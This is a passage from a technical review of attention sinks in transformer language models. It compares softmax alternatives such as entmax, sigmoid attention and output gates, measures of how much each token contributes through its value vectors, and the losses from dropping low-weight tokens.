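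Extra normalisation and the bounded function remove most of the massive activations but leave the sinks. Counting errors only at later positions removes most of the sinks but leaves the massive activations. The condition with the fewest sinks has a higher perplexity, but it also counts errors at only about half as many positions as the standard one. With a longer range of positions, perplexity returns to 10.0 and only 5.8% of heads have sinks.

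Most of these results don't bear on the theorem. The theorem concerns attention weights, so a model can lose its massive activations without contradicting it, and Ran-Milo explicitly excludes gated attention. The models trained on later positions do test the theorem, because they keep ordinary softmax.

Even these models don't contradict the theorem. If they have the usual 32 layers of 32 heads, 5.8% is still about 60 sink heads, and the multi-layer theorem requires a sink in only one layer. The measure also counts only heads with a high average weight on the sink, so it can miss heads that use the sink only occasionally. These models also fall outside the theorem's assumptions, because the proof depends on the model's output at positions 2 and 3, which this training ignores.

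The two papers' broader claims conflict. Ran-Milo calls sinks a necessary consequence of softmax attention, while Sun and colleagues call them a by-product of training on short contexts. The theorem supports necessity only for a model that must compute this kind of function, and predicting text well may not require any single head to compute one.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size, so a head could no longer output almost nothing by attending to a token with a small value vector. In a model with 152 million parameters, this greatly weakened the sinks. The validation loss fell from 2.78 to 2.74, so at least at that scale, a model can predict text without heads that output almost nothing.

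However, perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, so it could hide damage to a rarely used head. Sun and colleagues did not check whether their models still contain heads like the one in Gemma that responds to apostrophes. A more direct test of the idea of necessity would be to find such a head in a model trained only on later positions and see where its attention goes when there is no apostrophe.

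## What changes when softmax is replaced or relaxed

Training a model only on later positions removes most sinks while softmax stays in place, so softmax can't be their whole cause. Replacing softmax is a more direct way to test what it contributes. Softmax requires every weight in an attention row to be above zero and the weights to add up to one. Sparsemax and entmax allow weights of zero but still make each row add up to one. Sigmoid attention and softmax with an extra term in its denominator keep every weight above zero but don't require the weights to add up to one. ReLU attention drops both requirements.

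The table applies these functions to the scores from the earlier example, "the cat slept". The last column gives the total weight after subtracting 6 from every score.

| Function | "the" (score 0) | "cat" (2) | "slept" (1) | Total | Total, scores lowered by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
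| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 2.11 | 0.03 |
| ReLU | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first three functions depend only on differences between scores, so lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the attention weights. With the other three, a head's output is close to zero when all its scores are low.

### Exact zeros

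Martins and Astudillo defined sparsemax as the projection of a list of n scores onto the probability simplex, the set of all lists of n weights that are zero or positive and add up to one. The projection is the point of the simplex closest to the scores. For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The closest point is often on an edge or at a corner, where some weights are zero.

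Sparsemax computes attention weights by subtracting a threshold τ from every score and replacing negative results with zero, where τ is set so that the weights add up to one. For the scores 0, 2 and 1, τ is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 0. More than one score can receive weight when the scores are closer together. If they are half as large (0, 1 and 0.5), τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

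Entmax, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax:

a_j = max(0, (α − 1)s_j − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 the function approaches softmax. At α = 1.5, entmax halves the scores, subtracts τ and squares whatever is still positive. In the example τ is about 0.089, so "cat" gets (1 − 0.089)², or 0.83, and "the" gets zero.

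Since no weight can exceed one, entmax gives zero to any token that scores at least 1/(α − 1) below the top one, which is a gap of 2 at α = 1.5. Under softmax, a token that scores 10 above every other token has a weight of 0.96 among 1,000 tokens but only 0.02 among a million. Under entmax with α = 1.5, its weight is 1 at any length. The formula also implies that if the runner-up is g below the top score, with g less than 2, the top token has a weight of at least (g/2)², so a lead of 1 guarantees at least a quarter of the weight at any length.

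Entmax can therefore avoid dispersion, even when scores have a ceiling. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) show that the entropy of a row grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens above the threshold. That number can be far smaller than the length of the text, but it need not be. If thousands of tokens tie for the top score, entmax spreads the weight evenly over them, just as softmax does.

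Entmax can also discard relevant tokens in longer texts, because the scores usually cover a wider range and a larger share of the tokens falls below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues' adaptive version multiplies the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ before applying entmax. The model computes β and γ separately for each head and query. A positive γ makes attention sharper as the text grows, and a negative one keeps more tokens.

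They tested it on associative recall, where a text lists keys with their values and the model must return the values for several keys. The models had four layers and trained on texts of 64 tokens. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and had them find a passkey hidden in filler text. The first four columns give the percentage of right answers, and the last gives perplexity on scientific papers:

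| Method | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Passkey, 8,000 tokens | Passkey, 16,000 tokens | Perplexity, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 12.71 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6 | 26.7 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 12.31 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 10.07 |
| Adaptive entmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.01 |

Exact zeros alone do little for retrieval here. At 16,000 tokens, ordinary entmax finds the passkey 1.2% of the time, while Scalable-Softmax, which has no zeros but adjusts the scores to the context length, finds it 75.2% of the time. Ordinary entmax has better perplexity than Scalable-Softmax, however, and zeros account for nearly all of the perplexity gain. The two versions of entmax have almost the same perplexity but very different retrieval accuracy, so perplexity, which averages over all tokens, can hide the loss of a particular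 ability.

Keeping a fixed number of tokens works even worse. Softmax over the 32 highest-scoring tokens solved the recall task at the training length, but got only 6.2% right on texts four times as long.

Adaptive entmax isn't the best choice for every task. When copying a sequence 64 times the training length, it scored 86.6%, while Scalable-Softmax scored 95.8%. With a harder kind of hidden item, it found only 25.4% at 8,000 tokens. All the models in the table handle position in an unusual way, with half of their heads ignoring it and the other half lowering each attention score in proportion to distance. With entmax, this penalty creates a hard window, because sufficiently distant tokens fall below the threshold.

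Applying entmax to every token saves little time, since the program still has to compute all the scores to find the threshold. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applies it to blocks of tokens instead. A small attention step condenses the keys in each block into one summary key. The query is scored against these summaries, and entmax converts the scores to weights, some of them zero. With blocks of 64 tokens, a text of 16,000 tokens has only about 250 summaries. Softmax then distributes weight over the tokens in the blocks with nonzero weight. The number of blocks selected varies with the query, unlike in top-k selection. When the method skipped 75% of the text, its accuracy was comparable to that of full attention, and it ran up to 3.3 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for exact softmax attention.

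### Weights without a fixed total

Sigmoid attention computes each weight from its own score alone:

a_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_j))

With sigmoid attention, adding a token leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged, but the sum of the weights can become very large. If every score in a text of 2,048 tokens were 0, the weights would add up to 1,024, so these models need mostly negative scores.

Gu and colleagues used sigmoid attention to separate the effect of softmax's exponential from the effect of making the weights sum to one. In their 60-million-parameter models, 18.2% of heads had sinks with softmax and 0.4% with sigmoid attention. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the share rose to 30.2%. To measure sinks in models without a fixed total, they first rescaled the weights to sum to one. Since the divided version has no exponential of the kind softmax uses to compare scores,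 the fixed total must be responsible for most of the difference in sinks. The loss hardly differed: 3.73 with softmax, 3.70 with sigmoid attention and 3.74 with the divided version.

In the largest models tested, which had a billion parameters, sigmoid attention cut the share of heads with sinks from 45.1% to 2.5%, and massive activations did not appear. The loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07, which is about 3% higher perplexity. Fine-tuning the sigmoid model caused no instability.

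*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) suggests that the loss in quality from replacing softmax with sigmoid depends on the rest of the model's design. In its comparison of one-billion-parameter models with a distance penalty on the attention scores, sigmoid averaged 49.5 across nine benchmarks and softmax averaged 49.4. With rotated queries and keys, as in Llama, sigmoid averaged 48.3 and softmax 50.6. Both sigmoid models had an extra bias in the attention scores, and removing it from the model with rotated queries and keys lowered its average to 46.0. The gradients also fluctuated more than with softmax, although the loss curve stayed smooth.

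### An extra term in the denominator

A smaller change keeps softmax but adds a constant to its denominator. In 2023 Miller proposed adding 1, which has the same effect as adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes the later version in which each head learns the size of this term:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_i exp(s_i))

If Z is the sum of the exponentials, the head's output is the ordinary softmax output multiplied by Z / (Z + exp(b)). This factor is close to one when some token scores well above b and close to zero when Z is far below exp(b). It does not change the ratios between the weights, which is why a constant of this kind barely helped BlockSearch find the right document.

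Gu and colleagues' extra key with a zero value vector works similarly, except that its score depends on the query. It replaced the first token as the sink and removed the massive activations. But 73% of heads gave it a large weight, compared with 18% that had used the first token before. The increase may have occurred because the models no longer had to learn to create a sink.

The extra key needs a zero value vector to replace the first token as the sink. When Gu and colleagues gave the key a fixed value vector and increased that vector's length, the sink moved back to the first token. At the greatest length they tested in one direction, 1.5% of heads had a sink at the extra key and 25.9% had one at the first token.

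OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned term in every attention head of both models that lets the head pay no attention to any token. The models' layers alternate between attending to the whole text and attending to a window of 128 tokens. The term is especially needed in the windowed layers, because the first token soon falls outside the window and can't serve as a sink. Gu and colleagues found that the token at the start of each window usually doesn't become a sink instead.

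Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) measures the difference. Xiaomi trained test models with 32 billion parameters, with and without the term, and compared them with a model that attends to the whole text in every layer:

| Test model | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no extra term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
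| Mostly 128-token windows, learned term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

The term more than offsets the loss from the windows on the first two tests and has no effect on the third. The comparison doesn't show whether the term would also help a model without windows. Xiaomi adopted the term in MiMo-V2-Flash, a released model with 309 billion parameters and five window layers for every layer that covers the whole text. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an October 2026 successor that keeps the 128-token windows.

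A fixed term also works better for windows than for long texts. If the scores keep the same distribution, Z grows in proportion to the number of tokens. It grows about a thousandfold between 128 tokens and 131,072, the longest text gpt-oss handles. A head would need scores 6.9 lower to shut off equally well at the longer length.

### Gates on the output

A gate lets a head reduce its output without changing the softmax weights. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output by numbers between zero and one, which the model computes from the vector at the current position:

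o′ = σ(W x) ⊙ o

Here x is that vector, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They tried many variants in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Variant | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
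| Gate for each entry of the output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gates limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current position, and its value can get close to zero. A gate that can't go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact, as expected if heads use the first token to output nothing. Gates on the value vectors depend on the token that receives attention, so they can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for another. They remove most of the massive activations but leave a large sink, which is further evidence that a sink can exist without them.

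Removing the sink explains at most part of the better perplexity. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 achieves almost half the full improvement, even though the first token still receives 45.1% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices combine into a single linear map, and anything non-linear between them lets the model compute more functions. Extra parameters don't explain the gain. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, while adding 400 million elsewhere in the model lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

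Sun and colleagues' gated model also lost most of its sinks, but its perplexity stayed at 10.1. It is therefore less certain that gating lowers the loss than that it reduces sinks.

Qiu and colleagues found two other advantages of gates. When they doubled the learning rate, a 48-layer model ended at a perplexity of 7.3 with gates and 9.2 without. Gates also helped when they used YaRN to extend models trained with a context of 32,000 tokens to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER and the ungated one 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, they had scored 79.8 and 79.5, so the sink seems harmless within the training length. Qiu and colleagues suspect that YaRN changes the attention scores in a way that disturbs the sink.

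The gates add less than 2% to the running time. Tan and colleagues point out that the gates don't save time, because the model has already computed the scores and read the values when a gate closes. According to their survey, Alibaba uses output gates in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, and Moonshot AI uses them in Kimi K3. These models and gpt-oss keep softmax but relax its effect. The evidence for sigmoid attention and for entmax on every token comes from much smaller models.

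### Which features depend on softmax

The sink depends mainly on the weights having a fixed total, so a model can still need one when individual weights can be exactly zero. Entmax allows exact zeros but still meets the conditions of Ran-Milo's theorem, because its weights have a fixed total and, by a lemma of Vasylenko and colleagues, adding a token never raises the weight of another. A one-layer entmax model that solves the trigger task must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start marker when it outputs zero, as a softmax model must. Rectified softmax, like ReLU attention, allows both exact zeros and a total below one. *Softpick* (2025) reports neither sinks nor massive activations with it.

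Sigmoid attention doesn't prevent dispersion, because it still gives every token a weight above zero. Suppose the relevant token has a weight of 1 and every other token has a weight of 0.001. The relevant token keeps its weight at any length, but the others' combined weight grows from about 1 in a text of 1,000 tokens to about 100 in a text of 100,000. The relevant token's share of the total falls from about a half to about a hundredth. Whether this ruins the output depends on how much the other tokens' value vectors cancel out.

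Some concentration remains under every alternative, because tasks such as recall require a head to select a few tokens. The adaptive entmax models still pick out the right keys among 65,536 tokens, and in Qiu and colleagues' gated model, the last layer focuses more strongly on individual tokens than it does without gates. It is less clear how much of the concentration outside the sink comes from softmax. Varre and colleagues found less of it in a sigmoid model than in a softmax one, but sigmoid weights have no fixed total, so the comparison depends on rescaling them. After rescaling, a sigmoid head with weights of 0.001 on one token and 0.00001 on another has 99% of its weight on the first, although it passes on almost nothing from either.

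## How value vectors separate attention from influence

A large attention weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is short. It can even work against the output if that vector points the other way. To see this in one dimension, where every value is a single number, suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of −0.1, while a content token has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1. The head's output is

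0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.08 + 0.20 = 0.12

Dividing each term by 0.12 gives the tokens' signed shares of the output, which are −0.67 for the sink and 1.67 for the content token. The output's positive value comes entirely from the content token, and the sink cancels 40% of that token's contribution, even though the sink's attention weight is four times as large.

In a real head, the values are vectors, and an output matrix maps their weighted sum to the dimension of the residual stream. Because matrix multiplication is linear, we can apply this matrix to each value vector before taking the weighted sum. The head's output is then o = Σ_j a_j ṽ_j, where a_j is the attention weight on token j and ṽ_j is the token's projected value vector. A token's effect on this sum depends on its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector, and the direction of that vector relative to the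 output.

### Adding length

Clark and colleagues found that BERT gives large weights to separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage, but that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by measuring a_j‖ṽ_j‖, the norm (length) of each term in the sum, instead of the weight alone. They applied this norm-based analysis to all 144 heads of BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

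By this measure, the separators contribute little. The more weight they receive, the shorter their vectors tend to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). For ordinary words the correlation is −0.06, so short vectors offset large weights only for a few kinds of token. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but their average attention weights don't follow this trend. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues could match words to their translations more accurately from the lengths than from the weights.

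But a length has no sign, so norm-based analysis doesn't distinguish a term that adds to the output from one that subtracts. In the one-dimensional example, the two terms have lengths of 0.08 and 0.20, so the sink would count as 29% of the total even though it subtracts.

### Adding direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone include the direction in *Contribution Weights*. They define the contribution of token j as

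c_j = (o · a_j ṽ_j) / ‖o‖²

The dot product measures how far the token's term reaches along the direction of the output. The contributions add up to one because the terms add up to the output:

Σ_j c_j = (o · Σ_j a_j ṽ_j) / ‖o‖² = (o · o) / ‖o‖² = 1

Writing the dot product as two lengths times a cosine separates the three factors:

c_j = a_j × (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, ṽ_j)

For the sink in the example, this is 0.8 × (0.1 / 0.12) × (−1), or −0.67. Unlike an attention weight, a contribution can be negative or greater than one. A second version sets o to the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so the contributions add up to one over all tokens and heads. The tokens in a head that adds little to the layer's output then have only small contributions.

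With this second version, the first token makes only 14% of the contribution in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, despite receiving 71% of the attention. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it makes 24%. (The paper prints identical figures for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, so one of those rows may be a mistake.)

Contributions can be misleading when terms cancel. If the sink's value in the example were −0.24, the output would be 0.008 and the contributions would be −24 and 25. A token can also affect the output even if its contribution is zero. Suppose a token's term is (0, 1) and the other terms sum to (1, −1). The output is (1, 0), which is at right angles to the token's term, so the token's contribution is zero. Without that token, the output would be (1, −1), which is 41% longer and points 45 degrees away.

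### Removing tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contributions identify the tokens a model depends on by removing tokens and measuring the change in perplexity. They scored each token in each head by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They set the projected values of the chosen tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that each change carried through to the layers above. Comprehensiveness is the change in perplexity after removing the highest-scoring tokens, which should be large if the scores are right. Sufficiency is the change after removing the lowest-scoring ones, which should be small.

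One study compared four scores: the attention weight, the weight times the value's length, that product divided by the output's length, and the size of the contribution. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on texts of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb-Edu and the arithmetic test GSM8K. Contributions did best on both tests and raw attention weights did worst. Including the value's length helped, dividing by the output's length added little, and accounting for direction helped most. On question-answering tasks such as MMLU and BoolQ, Llama also kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when contributions determined which tokens to remove. The advantage was smaller, and sometimes absent, when a single ranking covered the whole model instead of one ranking per layer.

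The main tests never remove sinks, defined as tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start marker's vector. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removal by contribution did gradual damage. They conclude that attention weights overrate the sinks. I think this result is more awkward for them than they acknowledge, because comprehensiveness counts greater damage as a sign of a better score. Their ranking is therefore better at finding important content tokens, but a sink can be indispensable even though its contribution is small. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, removing the lowest-scoring tokens did early damage because most of the scoring methods ranked some of those sinks as unimportant.

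The collapse may happen because setting the first token's value to zero in the earliest layers removes its entire attention output, which the next feed-forward block needs to turn the token into a sink.

### Which factor matters most

Since a contribution is exactly the product of three factors, a regression on that product would explain all of its variance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left out one or two factors at a time to see how much each matters. The table gives the percentage of variance explained in Llama-3.1-8B on FineWeb-Edu, where length means the value's length relative to the output's:

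| Factors included | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Length | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Direction | 3.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Weight × length | 48.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Weight × direction | 30.5 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| Length × direction | 2.0 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

For later tokens, the attention weight is the best single predictor of influence, but it explains less than half of the variance. Adding the value vector's direction raises the explained variance to 83%, while adding its length raises it only to 58%. Length or direction alone explains almost nothing, because most tokens have weights near zero and contribute little whatever their value vectors are.

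For the first token, the attention weight explains only 8% of the variation in contribution. It explains even less when all tokens are in one regression, because the first token has large weights and small contributions, while later tokens' contributions follow their weights more closely, and a single slope can't fit both. In that regression, the value vector's length helps more than its direction because it corrects for the first token's short vector. The results on GSM8K are very similar.

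The paper overstates its finding when it describes the first token's contribution as independent of its attention weight. Adding the weight as a predictor alongside direction raises the variance explained from 52% to 61%. The relative length is also divided by the output's length, which depends on the weights.

### A sink that points the other way

Many accounts of the sink hold that attending to it lets a head do nothing, because the sink's value vector is short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that this vector's direction is also unusual. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while those of later tokens average about 0.2 with one another. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) separately measured five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.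 The sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one, and its median cosine similarity with the others was between −0.1 and −0.2 in every model.

Because of this opposition, more attention to the sink shrinks the output only until it reaches zero, after which the output grows in the opposite direction. In the one-dimensional example, if the sink's weight is a, the output is 1 − 1.1a, which is zero when a is about 0.91 and −0.1 when a is 1.

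For vectors, let w be the average of the other tokens' projected values, using their weights rescaled to add up to one. The output is then aṽ_1 + (1 − a)w, and

‖o‖² = a²‖ṽ_1‖² + 2a(1 − a)(ṽ_1 · w) + (1 − a)²‖w‖²

In most layers, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that ‖w‖ and ṽ_1 · w stay roughly constant within a head from one position to the next. The squared length is therefore close to a quadratic in a, with its minimum at

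a = (‖w‖² − ṽ_1 · w) / ‖w − ṽ_1‖²

This is below 1 whenever cos(ṽ_1, w) is less than ‖ṽ_1‖ / ‖w‖. A sink at right angles to the other values also meets that condition, so the evidence of opposition is the negative cosines, not the intermediate minimum alone.

Suppose, based on the averages above, that ordinary projected values have a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, and that the sink has a length of 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. If many tokens share the remaining weight evenly, the output is shortest when the sink's weight is 0.75, where its length is 0.14, compared with 0.20 when the sink has all the weight. With the same weight of 0.75, a sink with a value of zero would give a shorter output, with a length of 0.11.

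The direction of the sink's value vector therefore affects the output's direction more than its length. The value vectors of ordinary tokens partly share a direction, so many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens add up to a push in that direction. In this example, the sink cancels 60% of that push and adds a larger component at right angles to it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that this is the sink's function, and call the sink an information suppressor.

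To test this, they multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell towards zero. In this model, therefore, the short vector is useful, and the sink is not only a place to put spare attention weight. But scaling the vector shrinks both the part that opposes the other tokens and the part at right angles to them. The part at right angles is nearly the same in every text, and later layers may depend on it as a constant. Removing only the opposing part would be a better test of suppression.

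They also plotted the outputs of heads with and without the sink's value. Short outputs lay outside a cone containing 90% of the other tokens' values when the sink's value was included, but inside the cone when it was left out. This is weaker evidence, because an average of vectors from a narrow cone will almost always lie in the cone.

Models don't seem to need an opposing sink if they train with a different one, such as Gu and colleagues' extra key with a value of zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added a sink token to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The models averaged 46.8 on five benchmarks when the token's value was learned and 46.9 when it was zero. So an existing model may depend on its sink's direction even though training could have produced an equally good model without that dependence.

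### The same pattern with different values

Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish heads that use a sink to add nothing from heads that use it to broadcast, which means adding the same substantial vector at many positions. They prove that if a sink has at least 1 − ε of the weight and the output is no longer than δ, then

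‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where v_s is the sink's value and V is the length of the longest value. If the sink has 95% of the weight and the output is at most 5% as long as V, the sink's value can be at most about 10.5% as long as V. A longer value means the head can't be doing nothing.

DINOv2-G, an image model, has both kinds of sink. Sinks in the early and middle layers often have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers have value vectors of normal length. Setting the first kind to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing the second kind's contribution did change it.

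*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models that read both images and text, which an attention map alone would not reveal. It examined sinks among the image tokens at the layer where they were strongest. In models whose layers all attend to the whole input, these sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3–16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the output vector's direction, with a cosine of at least 0.98. In Google's Gemma-4, where some layers attend only to a sliding window, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them reduced the cosine to between 0.02 and 0.67.

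### From one layer to the answer

All these measures assess a token's contribution to the output of one head or one layer. That output is added to the residual stream, where later layers can amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. Contributions add up to one in every layer, including layers that have no effect on the answer.

Researchers can test a head's effect on the answer by patching, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that, when heads were patched one at a time, a few in the middle layers had a large effect on the answer and most of the others had little or none. A token can dominate the output of one of these low-effect heads and still have little or no influence on the answer through it.

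One response is to combine the two kinds of measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores a token by multiplying its value-weighted attention in a head by the effect of patching that head. The score excludes tokens that matter only to irrelevant heads, but it still ignores direction. It also divides a head's effect on the answer among tokens in proportion to the lengths of their terms, although a token with a short term could contribute most of the part of the output that changes the answer. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) keeps the two measurements separate, using the average length of a head's output as its contribution and setting that output to zero to find its causal effect.

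Even causal effects measured one head at a time can mislead, because the combined effect of several heads may differ from the sum of their individual effects. If two heads can each supply the same fact, the answer may stay the same when either one is removed but change when both are. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components would require testing every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model.

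## What is lost when low-weight tokens are dropped

Engineers have many times removed all the tokens with small attention weights at once, in nearly every head, and checked whether the model's answers get worse. They usually do this to make the model faster, but it also tests whether the small weights causally matter. It covers only one kind of combination of the model's components, and nobody can test them all.

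How much is lost depends on how the tokens are chosen. An oracle computes full attention and then keeps the tokens with the largest weights. This saves no work, but it shows what ideal selection by weight could achieve. A practical method has to predict those tokens from information that takes less compute to obtain, and a method that deletes tokens from the KV cache has to do so before later queries arrive. A model trained with sparse attention is a separate case because its parameters were learned under that restriction.

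### The error in one attention row

Suppose a head drops some tokens and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Let m be the total weight of the dropped tokens, or the omitted mass. Let u be the weighted average of the kept tokens' values and w the weighted average of the dropped tokens' values. The full output is a mixture of the two:

o = (1 − m)u + m w

After the drop, the head outputs u, so the error is

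u − o = m(u − w)

Yang and Li prove this identity for any choice of kept tokens. If m is 0.1 and the two averages are equal, dropping a tenth of the weight does not change the output. With the same m, if both averages have length 1 and point in opposite directions, the error has length 0.2, a quarter of the length of the original output.

The relative error can be larger when the head attends mostly to a sink. Suppose the sink's value vector is short, so the kept average has length 0.2, and the dropped average has length 0.5 at right angles to it. With the same omitted mass of 0.1, the error is 29% of the output's length.

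Dropping the sink is usually worse. If it holds 71% of the weight, rescaling multiplies each remaining weight by about 3.4, and a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a large vector. This fits the collapse Xiao and colleagues saw when the first tokens left the cache.

No value vector is longer than some maximum V, so u and w are at most 2V apart and the error is at most 2mV, where m is the omitted mass. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) derive a tighter bound in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*. The total variation distance between two lists of weights is half the sum of the absolute changes. The dropped tokens lose m in total and the kept tokens gain m, so this distance is exactly m. The error is then at most m times the largest distance between any kept value and any dropped value. For example, if all the values have length 1 and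 no kept value is more than 0.3 from a dropped one, an omitted mass of 0.1 causes an error of at most 0.03, compared with 0.2 under the first bound.

Tzachristas and colleagues also use bounds on the omitted mass to decide when a program can stop computing scores. On attention from BERT and on synthetic long texts, stopping early reduced the number of scores computed by a factor of two to four on average.

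The identity also implies that a head could recover its exact output by storing one extra vector, the weighted sum of the dropped values. Yang and Li tested whether the sum from a different document could replace it, keeping 64 of 4,000 tokens in five models. The error was 1.44 times as large as with no correction, and a random vector of the right length did about as badly. The contribution of the small weights is therefore specific to the text, at least in these models, and a constant can't replace it.

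This analysis covers only a single row of the attention matrix. How such errors grow or cancel over many layers is an open problem, so the effect on a model's answers has to be measured experimentally.

### An oracle that keeps the largest weights

Deshmukh and colleagues ran the oracle test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They left full attention in the first layer and restricted the others to the top tokens. According to the paper's text, keeping 2.5% of the tokens matched the score of full attention. (A caption in the same paper puts the figure at 5%.)

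On this task, the model could do without at least 95% of the attention weights in nearly every layer. It may still need more than 5% of the text, because each query has its own set of selected tokens, and a token dropped for one query may be essential to another. The oracle's selection also doesn't take the value vectors into account, so a different set of the same size might reproduce the output better.

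Answering a question of this kind requires a few facts, which suits a small selection. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, tested a wider range of tasks. They applied six selection methods to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. None of the methods involves retraining the model. The tolerance for dropping tokens varied greatly:

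| What the task requires | Example | Effect of dropping tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one place | A question about one document among many | Little loss with 1/20 of the attention |
| Several separate facts | 16 questions about chapters of a story | Substantial loss at 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Most of the text, or scattered evidence | List the chapters in which nobody buys anything | Loss at 1/2 to 1/3 with some methods |

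Averaging over these tasks, or testing only single questions, would hide the failures. Nawrot and colleagues left out summarisation because automatic scores for summaries are unreliable, so it is less clear how much dropping tokens harms summaries.

Longer texts needed a smaller fraction of the attention, but a larger number of tokens, to keep performance loss at the same level. With 1/20 of the attention, the average relative loss in performance was about 33% at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. Holding the loss near 20% took about 1,600 tokens at the shortest length, 2,200 at the middle one and 3,300 at the longest, so the required number roughly doubled as the text became four times as long.

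Dropping tokens can be worthwhile despite these losses. When both used the same computing resources, a large Qwen model with sparse attention often outperformed a smaller one with full attention.

### Missing the right tokens

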